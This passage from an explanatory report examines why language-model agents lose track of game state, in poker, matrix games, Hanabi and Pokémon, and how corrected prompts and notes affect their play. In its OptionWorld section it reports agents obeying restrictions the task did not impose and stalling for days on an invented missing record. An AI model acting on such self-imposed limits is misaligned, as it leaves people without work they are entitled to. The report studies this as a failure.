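Measurements in real models fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones. Shifting attention in Llama 3.1 8B from the old values to the current one raised accuracy from 41.7 to 88.6 per cent. This shift required knowing which value was current, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't provide a general remedy.

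In poker, interference should affect the facts that change most often, the pot and the stacks, and the wrong answers should be values that were correct earlier. In Silver's simulated hand, for example, o3 reported Kat's loss as $650, the amount she had put in before the river. But a single hand creates few old values. In the hand traced earlier, the big blind's stack takes only five values, and a betting history lists the bets but not the stacks that remain after them. Old stack values accumulate only if the agent's program restates the situation at each decision and keeps the earlier statements. With three decisions per hand, such a transcript would contain 300 pot figures after 100 hands.

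Kaggle's prompts carry a similar risk, because they keep up to 99 finished hands. If interference matters there, errors should become more common later in an episode, and the wrong cards a model reports should come from earlier hands. A researcher could test this by replacing the finished hands with unrelated text of the same length.

Recent mentions also affect which value a model reports. When the dialogue repeated an old value shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 75.5 to 94.5 per cent of the time. In a follow-up test, labelling the repeated value as out of date reduced this to 25.5 per cent. A poker agent could make the same error if its last reply mentioned the pot size from before a call.

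Interference can't explain the suit mistakes in GTO Wizard's benchmark, because each prompt covers a single hand and contains no cards from earlier ones. It also doesn't explain the king of diamonds that Claude Opus 4.5 put on the board, since that card wasn't in the hand.

### The right value inside a wrong answer

Researchers can also look for the missing fact in the network itself. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a fact from a model's internal activations. In its linear form, it multiplies the list of activations h by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

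q = softmax(Wh + b).

The researcher trains W and b on examples where the fact is known, leaves the language model unchanged, and tests the probe on new examples.

Guo and colleagues trained probes on dialogues in which a user's preferences changed, with 21 possible values. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3.2 to 6.4 per cent. The current value was usually present even when the model answered wrongly, though it was somewhat harder to read than when the model answered correctly.

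This is direct evidence that what a model reports can differ from what it holds, for a fact printed in the prompt. No comparable measurement exists for pots or cards in hold'em, but the same method would work on any open model. If a probe reads the correct pot of 4,800 from the activations while the model writes 3,200, more arithmetic practice won't help.

### Beliefs about concealed facts

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made the most detailed study of this gap in games. They used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

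- Matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time and a printed table gives their points. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 63 per cent of the time.
- A larger version of Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game. Three players each get one card from a deck of 20, start with 100 chips and bet for up to three rounds.
- The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

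Just before the model chose an action, the researchers used a linear probe to read a fact from its activations. They also gave the model the same history and asked it to state that fact.

| Fact | Kind of fact | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy in a matrix game | Concealed | Probe |
| Equilibrium of a matrix game, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Derived | Probe |
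| Opponent's card in Kuhn poker | Concealed | Probe |
| Secret word in The Chameleon | Concealed | Model's own report |
| Identity of the chameleon | Concealed | Probe |

The secret word is a weak exception because the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for it. Instead, they compared the activations with the model's stored representations of the 16 candidate words.

The poker probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on about 1,300 hands labelled with the opponent's true card. It could therefore learn what a bet of 15 usually meant from these particular players, while the model had to infer this from the rules and one hand's betting.

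In matrix games with Llama, Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probe itself was doing the inference by training an equally simple predictor on the printed payoffs and actions. This predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past actions, but did no better than chance on the equilibrium. Llama must therefore have done some of the computation needed to find the equilibrium. They report no such check for the poker card, so the probe may have done much of the inference there.

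One experiment did test facts that were in the prompt, which listed all of the opponent's past actions after 15 rounds of a matrix game. The researchers trained probes to read each action from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. The probes read the first and most recent actions most easily and needed the most training for those from the middle rounds. This measures how easily a probe can extract an action but doesn't show whether the model has lost it, and the result covers only this one model. If the pattern holds in poker, agents should overlook a bet on the flop more often than the first raise or the latest bet.

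### Belief updates over a game

In some of the matrix games, the prompt said that the opponent was one of two types. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. When the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first type by 0.28 / 0.63, or about 0.44. When the opponent plays B, it multiplies them by 0.72 / 0.37, or about 1.95. In logarithms, the correct change at round t for types z and z′ is

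Λₜ = log [π_z(aₜ) / π_z′(aₜ)],

where π_z(aₜ) is the probability that type z plays the observed action. The change in the model's own belief b is

Δₜ = log [bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log [bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)].

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between Δ and Λ over many games, where 1 means the changes are always in proportion. For the beliefs the probe decoded, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in matrix games, and by turn 3 in the poker game and The Chameleon. The changes also shrank. In Llama's matrix games, the decoded beliefs at first moved by about the right amount and later moved too little.

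This may be because the activations represent the share of rounds in which the opponent played A, though the paper doesn't propose this explanation. One more A can change that share by a half in round 2 but by at most a fifteenth in round 15, whereas Bayes' rule gives every observation the same weight. The model would then be averaging, which attention does easily, without multiplying by the number of rounds to get a sum.

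The researchers had no fixed strategies for the poker game from which to calculate the correct change, so they asked the opponent's model how likely it would have been to act as it did with each possible card. Drift in this game therefore means departure from what the opponents' own behaviour implied.

### From belief to action

In about 95 per cent of matrix games, the best response to the model's decoded belief would have earned more on average than the model's own choice. That percentage includes gains of any size, but the shortfall was substantial. Llama's play covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance from random to optimal play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

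Part of the loss came from a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B much less when B was best, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. The bias remained when the prompt listed the options in reverse order, so it was tied to the letter rather than the position. Adding the decoded belief to the prompt made the choices more balanced, but didn't consistently raise the payoffs.

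The prompts asked for only the action, without written reasoning. Newer models do better. If GPT-5.4 mini had played the best response to its stated belief, it would have earned more in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, and in 28.1 per cent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test, and their belief updates got worse more slowly.

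This study is mainly evidence about inference, since most of its targets are hidden facts. The researchers didn't test whether the models knew the pot or their own stacks. Their sample poker prompt gives the player's stack as 85 chips, although the listed bets of 15 and 5 leave 80 of the original 100. This error doesn't change the opponent's card, but a researcher who used such prompts to count stack errors would mark some correct calculations as wrong.

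### Why a readable fact may go unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain a fact, or enough information to work it out, but not that the model uses that fact to choose an action or write a reply. A network carries forward much of its prompt, including details irrelevant to the task, and a probe can learn to read those too.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use the decoded beliefs by shifting their activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief, such as a stronger card in the opponent's hand. In around 70 per cent of matrix-game trials, this moved the models' choices towards those they made when the belief was true, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In the poker game, the result for gpt-oss was about chance. The decoded beliefs thus had only a weak influence on play. The models may choose poor actions despite good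 beliefs, or they may rely on information that the probe doesn't capture.

A model can also play well when a probe finds little. In one version of the two-type game, the types differed only in their payoffs, and the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without working out the type.

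Guo and colleagues corrected many wrong answers by pushing the final activations towards the current value, but they had to supply that value themselves. A push near the end of the computation can also make a model produce the right word without fixing whatever went wrong earlier.

For the suit mistakes in GTO Wizard's benchmark, it would be better to probe for whether the hand is suited than for the suit of one card. A probe that reads "the second card is a spade" shows very little, because the prompt contains the letter and the network only has to carry it forward. A linear probe can't work out from the two separate suits whether they match, so it can detect a suited hand only if the network has already compared them. If this probe reads "unsuited" while the model writes "suited", the error arose in the reply. If the probe also reads "suited", the model probably misread the cards.

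## What a wrong fact costs

A wrong fact costs an agent chips only if it leads to a worse action. The number of chips an agent loses to errors therefore depends not just on its error rate, but also on how often an error changes a decision and how much worse the new decision is.

### From a wrong pot to a wrong fold

In the hand traced earlier, the agent in the small blind faces a river bet of 2,400. Calling would make the final pot 9,600, so the agent needs a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even. Suppose the agent missed the call on the flop and puts the pot before this bet at 3,200 instead of 4,800. It then calculates a final pot of 8,000 and a break-even chance of 2,400 / 8,000, or 30 per cent.

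If the agent's real chance of winning is 27 per cent, it folds when it should call. Folding wins nothing from this point on, while calling would win an average of

0.27 × 9,600 − 2,400 = 192 chips.

The error has cost 1.92 big blinds.

With a 40 per cent chance of winning, the same error costs nothing, because the agent would call with either the right or the wrong pot size. With a 20 per cent chance, it would fold either way. The error matters only between 25 and 30 per cent, where its cost rises from zero to almost 480 chips. If every chance of winning from 0 to 100 per cent were equally likely, the error would change one decision in 20 and cost an average of 240 chips when it did, which works out to 12 chips, or 0.12 big blinds, per error.

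The misread raise from the same hand leads to an even smaller loss here. It makes the pot 400 chips too large, so the agent thinks it needs 24 per cent equity to call and loses at most 96 chips by calling too readily. A wrong pot size can also distort the agent's own bets. An agent that means to bet half the pot on the river would bet 1,600 chips instead of 2,400. Estimating the resulting loss takes a solver, because it depends on how the opponent responds to each bet size.

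In general, if an error occurs in a share r of hands, changes the action with probability q, and costs c big blinds on average when it does, the loss in bb/100 is

L = 100 × r × q × c.

For an agent that gets the pot wrong in 2 per cent of its hands, the illustration above gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.24 bb/100.

Some errors are far more dangerous. GPT-4 imagined five of a kind on the board, so it expected a split pot whatever the players held. A player who believes this would expect to profit from calling a bet of any size, since half the final pot is always worth more than the call. Many hands beat the one GPT-4 actually had, so acting on that belief could cost a whole stack of 200 big blinds.

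### Results with the luck removed

The GTO Wizard benchmark measures the total loss from all of a model's mistakes. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's poker program, which is too few to judge a model by its chip count alone. In a 2015 match, the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, and even that result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites the match as a reason for its method, which removes much of the luck from a poker result.

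AIVAT starts from an estimate u of how much each situation is worth to the player. For every card dealt, it adds a correction to the result,

E[u(a)] − u(o),

where o is the card that came and the average E runs over all the cards a that could have come. A lucky card produces a negative correction and an unlucky one a positive correction. Because the probabilities of the deal are known exactly, the corrections average out to zero. They reduce the noise without favouring either player, even if the estimates u are poor, although better estimates remove more of it.

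GTO Wizard's program chooses between actions with known probabilities, so the same correction works for the luck in its choices. AIVAT also replaces the cards the program held with a weighted average over all the cards it could have held while playing the same way. AIVAT can't correct for randomness in the language model's choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

Adjusting for luck turns GPT-5.4's win of 29.1 bb/100 in actual chips into a loss of 17.8 bb/100. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard's program might have held reduces the win to 5.5. The rest of the change comes from subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's unlucky choices.

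| Agent | Actual chips (bb/100) | After AIVAT (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always goes all in | −332.4 | −380.6 | 2.2 |

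For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 against their usual opponents. The differences among the top three models are well within the margin of error, as is the difference between GPT-5.4 without reasoning and an agent that folds every hand. Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's result by about 40 bb/100, but Provost and colleagues don't report how often the model misread its cards in either mode. The gain could come from fewer misreadings, better judgement or both.

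The benchmark paper lists these results in two tables with different margins. For GPT-4 and all the Claude and Gemini models, the margin in one table is about 1.96 times that in the other, while the GPT-5 models have the same margin in both. Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95 per cent interval, so one table probably mixes the two measures. That table lists a margin of 8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.3, which makes the Claude result look much less certain than it is. The paper also lists GPT-4o's result as both −64.9 and −60.9 bb/100, and the second figure fits the published corrections.

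Scores for newer models are scarce. GTO Wizard says on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no language model has beaten the program, but in June 2026 its score table contained only "Coming soon". Li and colleagues tested two newer models against the same program with a plain prompt in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.8, so neither result clearly differs from GPT-5.3's.

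Kaggle's Game Arena includes later models, but it tests them against one another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 28 models on their results in heads-up hold'em. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82. These results show which model is stronger, but not how much either would lose to a near-optimal opponent.

### How much suit mistakes could explain

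Provost and colleagues write that errors about the cards "likely explain some, but not all" of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard's program. In their data, GPT-5.3 mistook its suits in about 2 hands out of 100 and lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. By a rough calculation that isn't in their paper, each suit mistake would have to cost about 8 big blinds on average to account for the whole loss.

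That is implausibly high. The agent that folds every hand loses 0.65 big blinds per hand, and the one that goes all in every time, whatever its cards, loses 3.8. A suit mistake would have to cost more than twice as much as going all in blindly. Even allowing for sampling error, with the smallest loss and the highest error rate that the data reasonably allow (10.1 bb/100 and 2.4 per cent), each mistake would have to cost 4.2 big blinds, which is still more than going all in blindly.

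The real cost is probably much lower. Against random cards, a suited hand wins only two or three percentage points more often than the same ranks unsuited. In three of the five printed examples, the model raised from the small blind with an unsuited ace-six, king-jack or queen-ten, which are normal raises in a two-player game. In the fourth, it called a small raise with an unsuited queen-nine, which is also normal. In the fifth, nobody could have a flush on the river, so the suits of the model's cards hardly mattered. These five errors may have cost nothing, though a solver would have to confirm it.

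Even if every suit mistake cost as much as folding an average hand, 0.65 big blinds, the total would be 1.3 bb/100, or 8 per cent of GPT-5.3's loss. This is good evidence that suit mistakes don't account for the whole loss. They probably account for some of it, but the published data don't demonstrate that.

Provost and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "these minor hallucinations compound" and keep even the best models from approaching their program's level. An error can compound only within a single hand, because the stacks reset between hands and the prompt covers only the current one. Within that hand, a wrong belief before the flop may affect every later bet.

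The benchmark's scoring also doesn't penalize some bad play. Near-optimal strategies often mix two actions that are worth the same, such as calling with a hand half the time and folding it the other half. If a suit mistake switches the model from one to the other, its score doesn't drop. A player who mixes them in the wrong proportions becomes predictable, but GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits this.

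These estimates cover only suit mistakes. Nobody has published how often GPT-5.3 misreads a board, miscounts a pot or invents an opponent's action, and a few severe errors could matter more than a hundred mild ones. GPT-5.3's luck-adjusted loss over 5,000 hands was about 800 big blinds, or four full stacks. Four errors as costly as the worst case for GPT-4's five of a kind would account for all of it. Neither of the two GPT-5.3 examples that Provost and colleagues print contains an error of that kind, but two examples are too few to rule such errors out.

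### Correcting the fact and replaying the hand

An experiment could settle what share of the loss comes from state-tracking errors:

1. Find every hand in which the agent states a false fact, by comparing its replies with the engine's log.
2. Return to the first decision affected by the error and ask for an action again, with the same prompt plus one sentence that corrects the fact.
3. Repeat this several times, because the model's choices vary, and keep the correction in place for the rest of the hand.
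4. Use a solver to calculate what each action is worth with the true cards and pot.

If the agent chooses action a with probability p(a) while it has the fact wrong and p′(a) after the correction, and the action is worth Q(a) big blinds, the error's cost at that decision is

Σₐ [p′(a) − p(a)] × Q(a).

In the river example, Q is 1.92 for calling and 0 for folding. If the correction raised the agent's chance of calling from 20 to 90 per cent, the error would have cost 0.7 × 1.92, or about 1.3 big blinds. Adding up these costs over all affected hands and dividing by the total loss would give the share of the loss due to such errors.

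If the researcher estimates p(a) by rerunning the original prompt, some of the new replies will get the fact right, and counting those would understate the loss from the error. A control in which the added sentence restates a fact the agent already had right would show whether a reminder changes its play even when it corrects nothing. The correction may also have no effect, because models don't always act on the facts and beliefs they state. In that case, the wrong fact did not cause the loss.

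GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands cost $1,041 to run, about 21 cents each, and roughly 100 of them contained a suit mistake. Replaying each of those hands ten times with the correction and ten times without it would cost about $400.

No one appears to have published this experiment for hold'em. Kingston and colleagues scored every decision that three models made in five small games. They describe a three-stage programme of measuring the failures, explaining them and intervening, but their paper covers only the first stage.

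### Replayed failures in assistant work

The closest experiments come from outside poker. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. An agent has to notice problems in a stream of messages and records and resolve them before a deadline. For example, an insurer might list a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt. The researchers saved the state of some failed runs, changed one thing and let the agent continue.

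In one experiment, a Gemini model received facts that it had failed to retrieve. At two of three saved points, it then completed the task in all three attempts, compared with none when it continued unaided. When it received the same facts in a table with the rows and columns swapped, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each of those points. The experiment had only a few attempts and no version that reminded the model of the task without adding facts, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder.

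In another experiment, researchers corrected a false statement, as the poker replay would. They gave the model Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact someone, and counted how often it made an inquiry that the rules allowed. They ran 60 trials with each version of the note.

| Note | Permitted inquiries |
|---|---|
| False ban kept | 5 of 60 |
| False ban reworded | 8 of 60 |
| False ban corrected | 60 of 60 |

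The reworded note shows that not just any change to the text would have helped. This is strong evidence that a single false statement can block an action and that correcting it restores the action. But the researchers planted the error, and they measured whether the agent made the inquiry, not whether the task turned out better. In a separate experiment, a reminder prompted an agent to resume work on a scheduling conflict on day 22, the day of the deadline, but the agent didn't carry out the solution until day 27, five days late.

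Zhang and colleagues also classified 1,936 agent failures, giving each a single label for its main problem. The failures came from six systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which attempted 192 tasks three times each and completed between 24 and 62 per cent of them.

| Main problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did not obtain, combine or retain the facts it needed | 30.2% |
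| It missed an available action or chose an unsuitable one | 21.3% |
| It obeyed a restriction that the task did not impose | 18.9% |
| It had the state wrong or failed to update it | 6.4% |
| It carried out an action incorrectly | 2.0% |
| The record did not show the main problem | 21.3% |

The share of state and updating errors ranged from 1.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek's model. In this kind of work, missing information caused many more failures than a wrong state did.

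The 6.4 per cent isn't comparable with the 2 per cent in poker. Provost and colleagues counted hands that contained a suit mistake, whether or not it cost anything, while Zhang and colleagues started from failed tasks and looked for the main cause of each failure. An OptionWorld agent that got a fact wrong but still completed the task would not appear in Zhang and colleagues' table. The 6.4 per cent also doesn't estimate how much of a poker loss comes from wrong facts, because it gives every failed task equal weight, while one poker error can cost a hundred times as much as another.

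The opportunities for error also differ. A poker agent receives its cards and the board in every prompt, but an OptionWorld agent has to find most of its facts and can fail to look them up.

The categories also divide errors differently. Some of the failures in the first row involve facts that the agent read and then lost, which would count as state-tracking errors in poker. The third row includes invented facts. In one case, a request failed because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing, saved a note to wait for it, and was still waiting five days later, although nothing indicated that the record was necessary. If all the failures in the third row counted as state-tracking errors, the share would rise from 6.4 to about 25 per cent.

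## Showing the agent its state or having it keep notes

A builder can try to prevent state-tracking errors by changing only the text the agent reads. The prompt can include more facts or state them more clearly, or the agent can write notes for later use. For example, if the prompt includes the pot size, the agent doesn't have to calculate it. But the models in GTO Wizard's benchmark misread cards that were already in every prompt, and only changing how the prompt presents the facts could help with errors of that kind.

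### One decision, two prompts

Take the river decision from the hand traced earlier, and suppose the small blind holds the ace of hearts and the six of spades. A prompt in compact notation, with roughly the contents of GTO Wizard's, might look like this:

```
Round: river
Board: Kd9c6h4d2c
Hole cards: Ah6s
Pot: 4800 (completed rounds), 7200 (total)
Stacks: 17600 (you), 15200 (opponent)
Actions: b200 b800 c / k b1600 c / k k / b2400
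Legal: fold, call, raise (min 4800, max 17600)
```

The program could present the same decision like this:

```
BETTING SO FAR (bets and raises are totals for the round)
Preflop: you raised to 200, the opponent raised to 800, you called.
Flop: the opponent checked, you bet 1,600, the opponent called.
Turn: the opponent checked, you checked.
River: the opponent bet 2,400.
```

SITUATION NOW (river, your turn)
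Your cards: ace of hearts and six of spades (different suits)
Board: king of diamonds, nine of clubs, six of hearts,
       four of diamonds, two of clubs
Your best hand: a pair of sixes
Pot, including the opponent's bet: 7,200
Amount to call: 2,400
Chance of winning needed to break even on a call: 25%
Your stack: 17,600
Opponent's stack: 15,200
You may fold, call, or raise to a total of 4,800 to 17,600.
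```

In the second version of the prompt, no letter can stand for both "spades" and "suited", and the text includes a note that the suits differ. The prompt also includes the name of the finished hand, because some models that could find their cards in a list still got the hand's rank wrong. It gives one pot figure instead of two, and the agent no longer has to find the amount to call in the last entry of the history.

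The betting history lists each action and who took it, but leaves out the pot after each round because models often report an old value in place of the current one. For the same reason, the current figures come last, close to where the model answers. If the program keeps one conversation going over several decisions, it should replace the old block of figures at each decision instead of adding another.

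The program can safely print the 25 per cent because it is calculated from the pot and the bet. If the program also estimated the agent's actual chance of winning, it would take over part of the agent's judgement, which may be a good idea but goes beyond fixing state tracking.

Exact software should write the whole block. The block is then a verified state summary, like the ones that kept Şenol's ledgers far more accurate over 100 turns. The software needs testing too, since one mistake in it would mislead the agent in every hand.

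The closest evidence on giving the model derived facts comes from Pokémon battles, where a creature's type, such as grass or fire, affects how much damage it takes. The prompt in *PokeLLMon* (2024) at first listed the types and left the model to infer which creature had the advantage. To reduce hallucinations, the researchers then added each creature's strengths and weaknesses to the prompt. Facts added this way can be wrong. The paper's sample sentence describes Charizard as weak to fire moves, but Charizard is a fire type and resists them.

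*Porimon* (2026), a later agent built on the same design, also looks up exact damage figures in a calculator and keeps notes from one battle to the next. When the researchers tested the components separately, the added game information contributed to the agent's advantage, but the results for the long-term notes were inconclusive.

### Hanabi with the deductions supplied

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a shared token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team scores a point for each card it adds to five coloured stacks that run from 1 to 5.

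A player's own cards are concealed, but the player can derive facts about them from the public hints. If a hint marks two cards as red, the player's other cards are not red. These deductions have to stay with their cards when the cards change position. When a player plays the second of four cards, the third and fourth each move up one place and a new, unknown card takes the last place. An agent that overlooks the shift will apply the played card's hints to the card now in second place.

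*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models, with every seat in a team filled by a copy of the same model. In each of the two main settings, a model played ten fixed deals with each team size, or 40 games. The study gave its three settings names from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- **Watson:** The prompt gives the basic state, including the stacks, the tokens, the discards, the teammates' cards and the direct hints about every hand.
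- **Sherlock:** The game engine adds its deductions, listing the colours and numbers that each card could still have. The prompt also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities step by step.
- **Mycroft:** The engine supplies no deductions and doesn't show which hints the teammates have received. The agent writes its own deductions about every hand, and its next prompt includes them, along with its previous reasoning and the previous game state.

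Reasoning models generally scored above 13 out of 25, even in Watson, while non-reasoning models scored below 10. Sherlock raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 2.9 points but o4-mini's by only 0.6. It lowered the score of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points.

In one Sherlock game, a non-reasoning model correctly identified its card as the yellow 5 and the top of the yellow stack as a 2. It wrote that the next yellow card should be a 3, then played the 5 anyway. The model had the facts right, so displaying them more clearly would not have prevented the mistake. The researchers blame conflicting instructions, since the prompt also included an instruction to save 5s.

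Sherlock adds advice and instructions as well as deductions, so these results don't show what the deductions alone contribute. In a smaller comparison that comes closer to isolating their effect, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each of five prompts. Three were versions of a prompt from *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of planning and social reasoning.

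| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench, with the engine's deductions | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench, without deductions | 15.4 |
| SPIN-Bench, without deductions or discards | 14.2 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the deductions raised the score by 0.9 points. Restoring them and instructing the model to use them in calculating probabilities raised it by another 0.7. The researchers conclude that the model made little use of the deductions until the prompt required it to.

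Differences this small could easily be noise. The study gives the variation in Sherlock's scores on this deal as about 1.2 points. If that is the standard deviation of single runs, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.54 points. The differences of 0.9 and 0.7 are then about 1.7 and 1.3 standard errors, below the 2.1 needed for significance in a conventional test with so few runs.

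The full 1.6-point difference between the first SPIN-Bench prompt and Sherlock would pass that test, but Sherlock also adds card counts and a notice of the final round. All 50 runs used the same deal, so even a reliable difference might not carry over to other deals. The comparison suggests that a builder shouldn't assume a model will use a fact just because it is in the prompt, but it doesn't show that supplying deductions does harm.

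### Hanabi with the agent's own notes

Mycroft was tested with four of the strongest reasoning models, and all four scored lower than with Sherlock: o3 by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini by 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.7 each.

The notes look less useful when Mycroft is compared with Watson, where the agents kept no notes but the prompt listed every player's hints. In Mycroft, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3. Both had scored about 14.5 in Watson, calculated from the published differences. Grok-3-mini's notes roughly made up for the missing list, but o4-mini scored about three points lower with its own notes than with the list, even though the Mycroft prompt also included strategy advice.

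To measure the notes directly, the researchers had o4-mini rate them from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engine's correct deductions in five-player games on five of the deals.

| What the judge rated | o4-mini | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the deductions | 0.325 | 0.571 |
| Use of earlier turns | 0.202 | 0.391 |
| Consistency and completeness | 0.216 | 0.409 |
| Overall | 0.252 | 0.459 |

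The ratings fall in the same order as the game results, but an overall rating of 0.459 doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the entries were right. A program could have counted the wrong entries exactly, because the engine had already produced the correct deductions.

The judge also made mistakes. In one printed example, it criticised o4-mini for not shifting a teammate's cards after a discard. The previous notes had listed all four cards as completely unknown, so shifting them would not have changed the notes.

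The same example contains a real error. On turn 10, o4-mini's notes correctly ruled out yellow and the number 2 for its first three cards. It then played its fourth card, which left those three in place. On turn 15, it correctly recorded a new hint about red cards but again listed yellow as possible for the first card and 2 as possible for all three, even though its earlier notes were in the prompt. The new notes were vaguer than they should have been, but they didn't rule out any card it actually held.

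Grok-3-mini's printed error lasted longer. The record implies that on the first turn of the game it told a teammate which of their cards were 1s. Its notes on turn 6 left out this hint, and on turn 11 it repeated the incomplete entry word for word. By then, the hint could have appeared nowhere else in the prompt. The prompt's layout may have contributed to the error, because it lists the other players' moves since the agent's last turn but shows the agent's own move only in the copy of its reply. The omission probably did no harm on turn 11, since the hint Grok-3-mini chose was useful anyway.

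### Training a small model

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Training it to imitate replies from o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its Sherlock score by about 21 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing moves that o3 had rated highly, worked much better. They tested the resulting model on five new deals with each team size.

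| Setting | Before training | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 4.8 | 12.3 | 156% |
| Mycroft | 1.7 | 8.3 | 388% |

The study's summary reports a gain of "up to 156%", which is the Sherlock figure. The percentage gain for Mycroft is larger because the untrained model scored so low there.

The trained model plays better, but these results don't show that it also tracks the state better. The reward depended only on the chosen move, and the researchers did not have the judge rate the trained model's notes. The scores are ambiguous too, because relying on its own notes lowered the model's score by 3.1 points before training and 4.0 afterwards, while its Mycroft score rose from 35 to 67 per cent of its Sherlock score.

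The evidence cited for better tracking includes a test outside the game, in which accuracy on multiple-choice questions about events in texts of 800,000 tokens rose from 37.2 to 43.6 per cent. Better state tracking could explain this, but so could a more general improvement in reading. Comparing the notes from before and after training with the engine's deductions would show directly whether tracking improved.

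### How a false note survives

A wrong note does more harm than a wrong statement that the next prompt leaves out, because the note returns at every turn and the agent treats it as a premise. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this happening to an agent that played Pokémon Blue, an adventure game that takes the agent hundreds of hours. The agent's program summarized past play every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. The model also kept a list of goals.

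In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Because of its training, Gemini 2.5 Pro several times treated the Tea as required and spent many hours looking for it.

The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game spreads through the goals and summaries. The model can then pursue an impossible goal for a long time. A goal such as "find the Tea" assumes that the item exists, so the model rereads the false premise whenever it checks what to do next. Failing to find the Tea doesn't refute the premise, because the model can always look somewhere else.

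Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations. The report lists this critic as one source of the fixations. A critic that reads only the agent's context has no independent way to check whether that context is correct.

For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The model avoided several of its earlier hallucinations, but the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. The report gives no error counts for either run, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

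*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a false note causes harm. The researchers left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks to stack and hills to climb. The conversation restarted every hour, and only the agents' files carried over. The researchers then gave these agents four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with agents that had no notes.

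The notes usually helped. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, two of the experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

One agent's notes contained the false claim that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this claim, then ran the agent five times with the edited notes and five times with the original ones. It built significantly taller towers with the edited notes. Since only the notes differed, the false claim must have caused at least part of the poor result.

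An agent that believes placing doesn't work will stop placing blocks, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. Another agent had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. The files also grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything.

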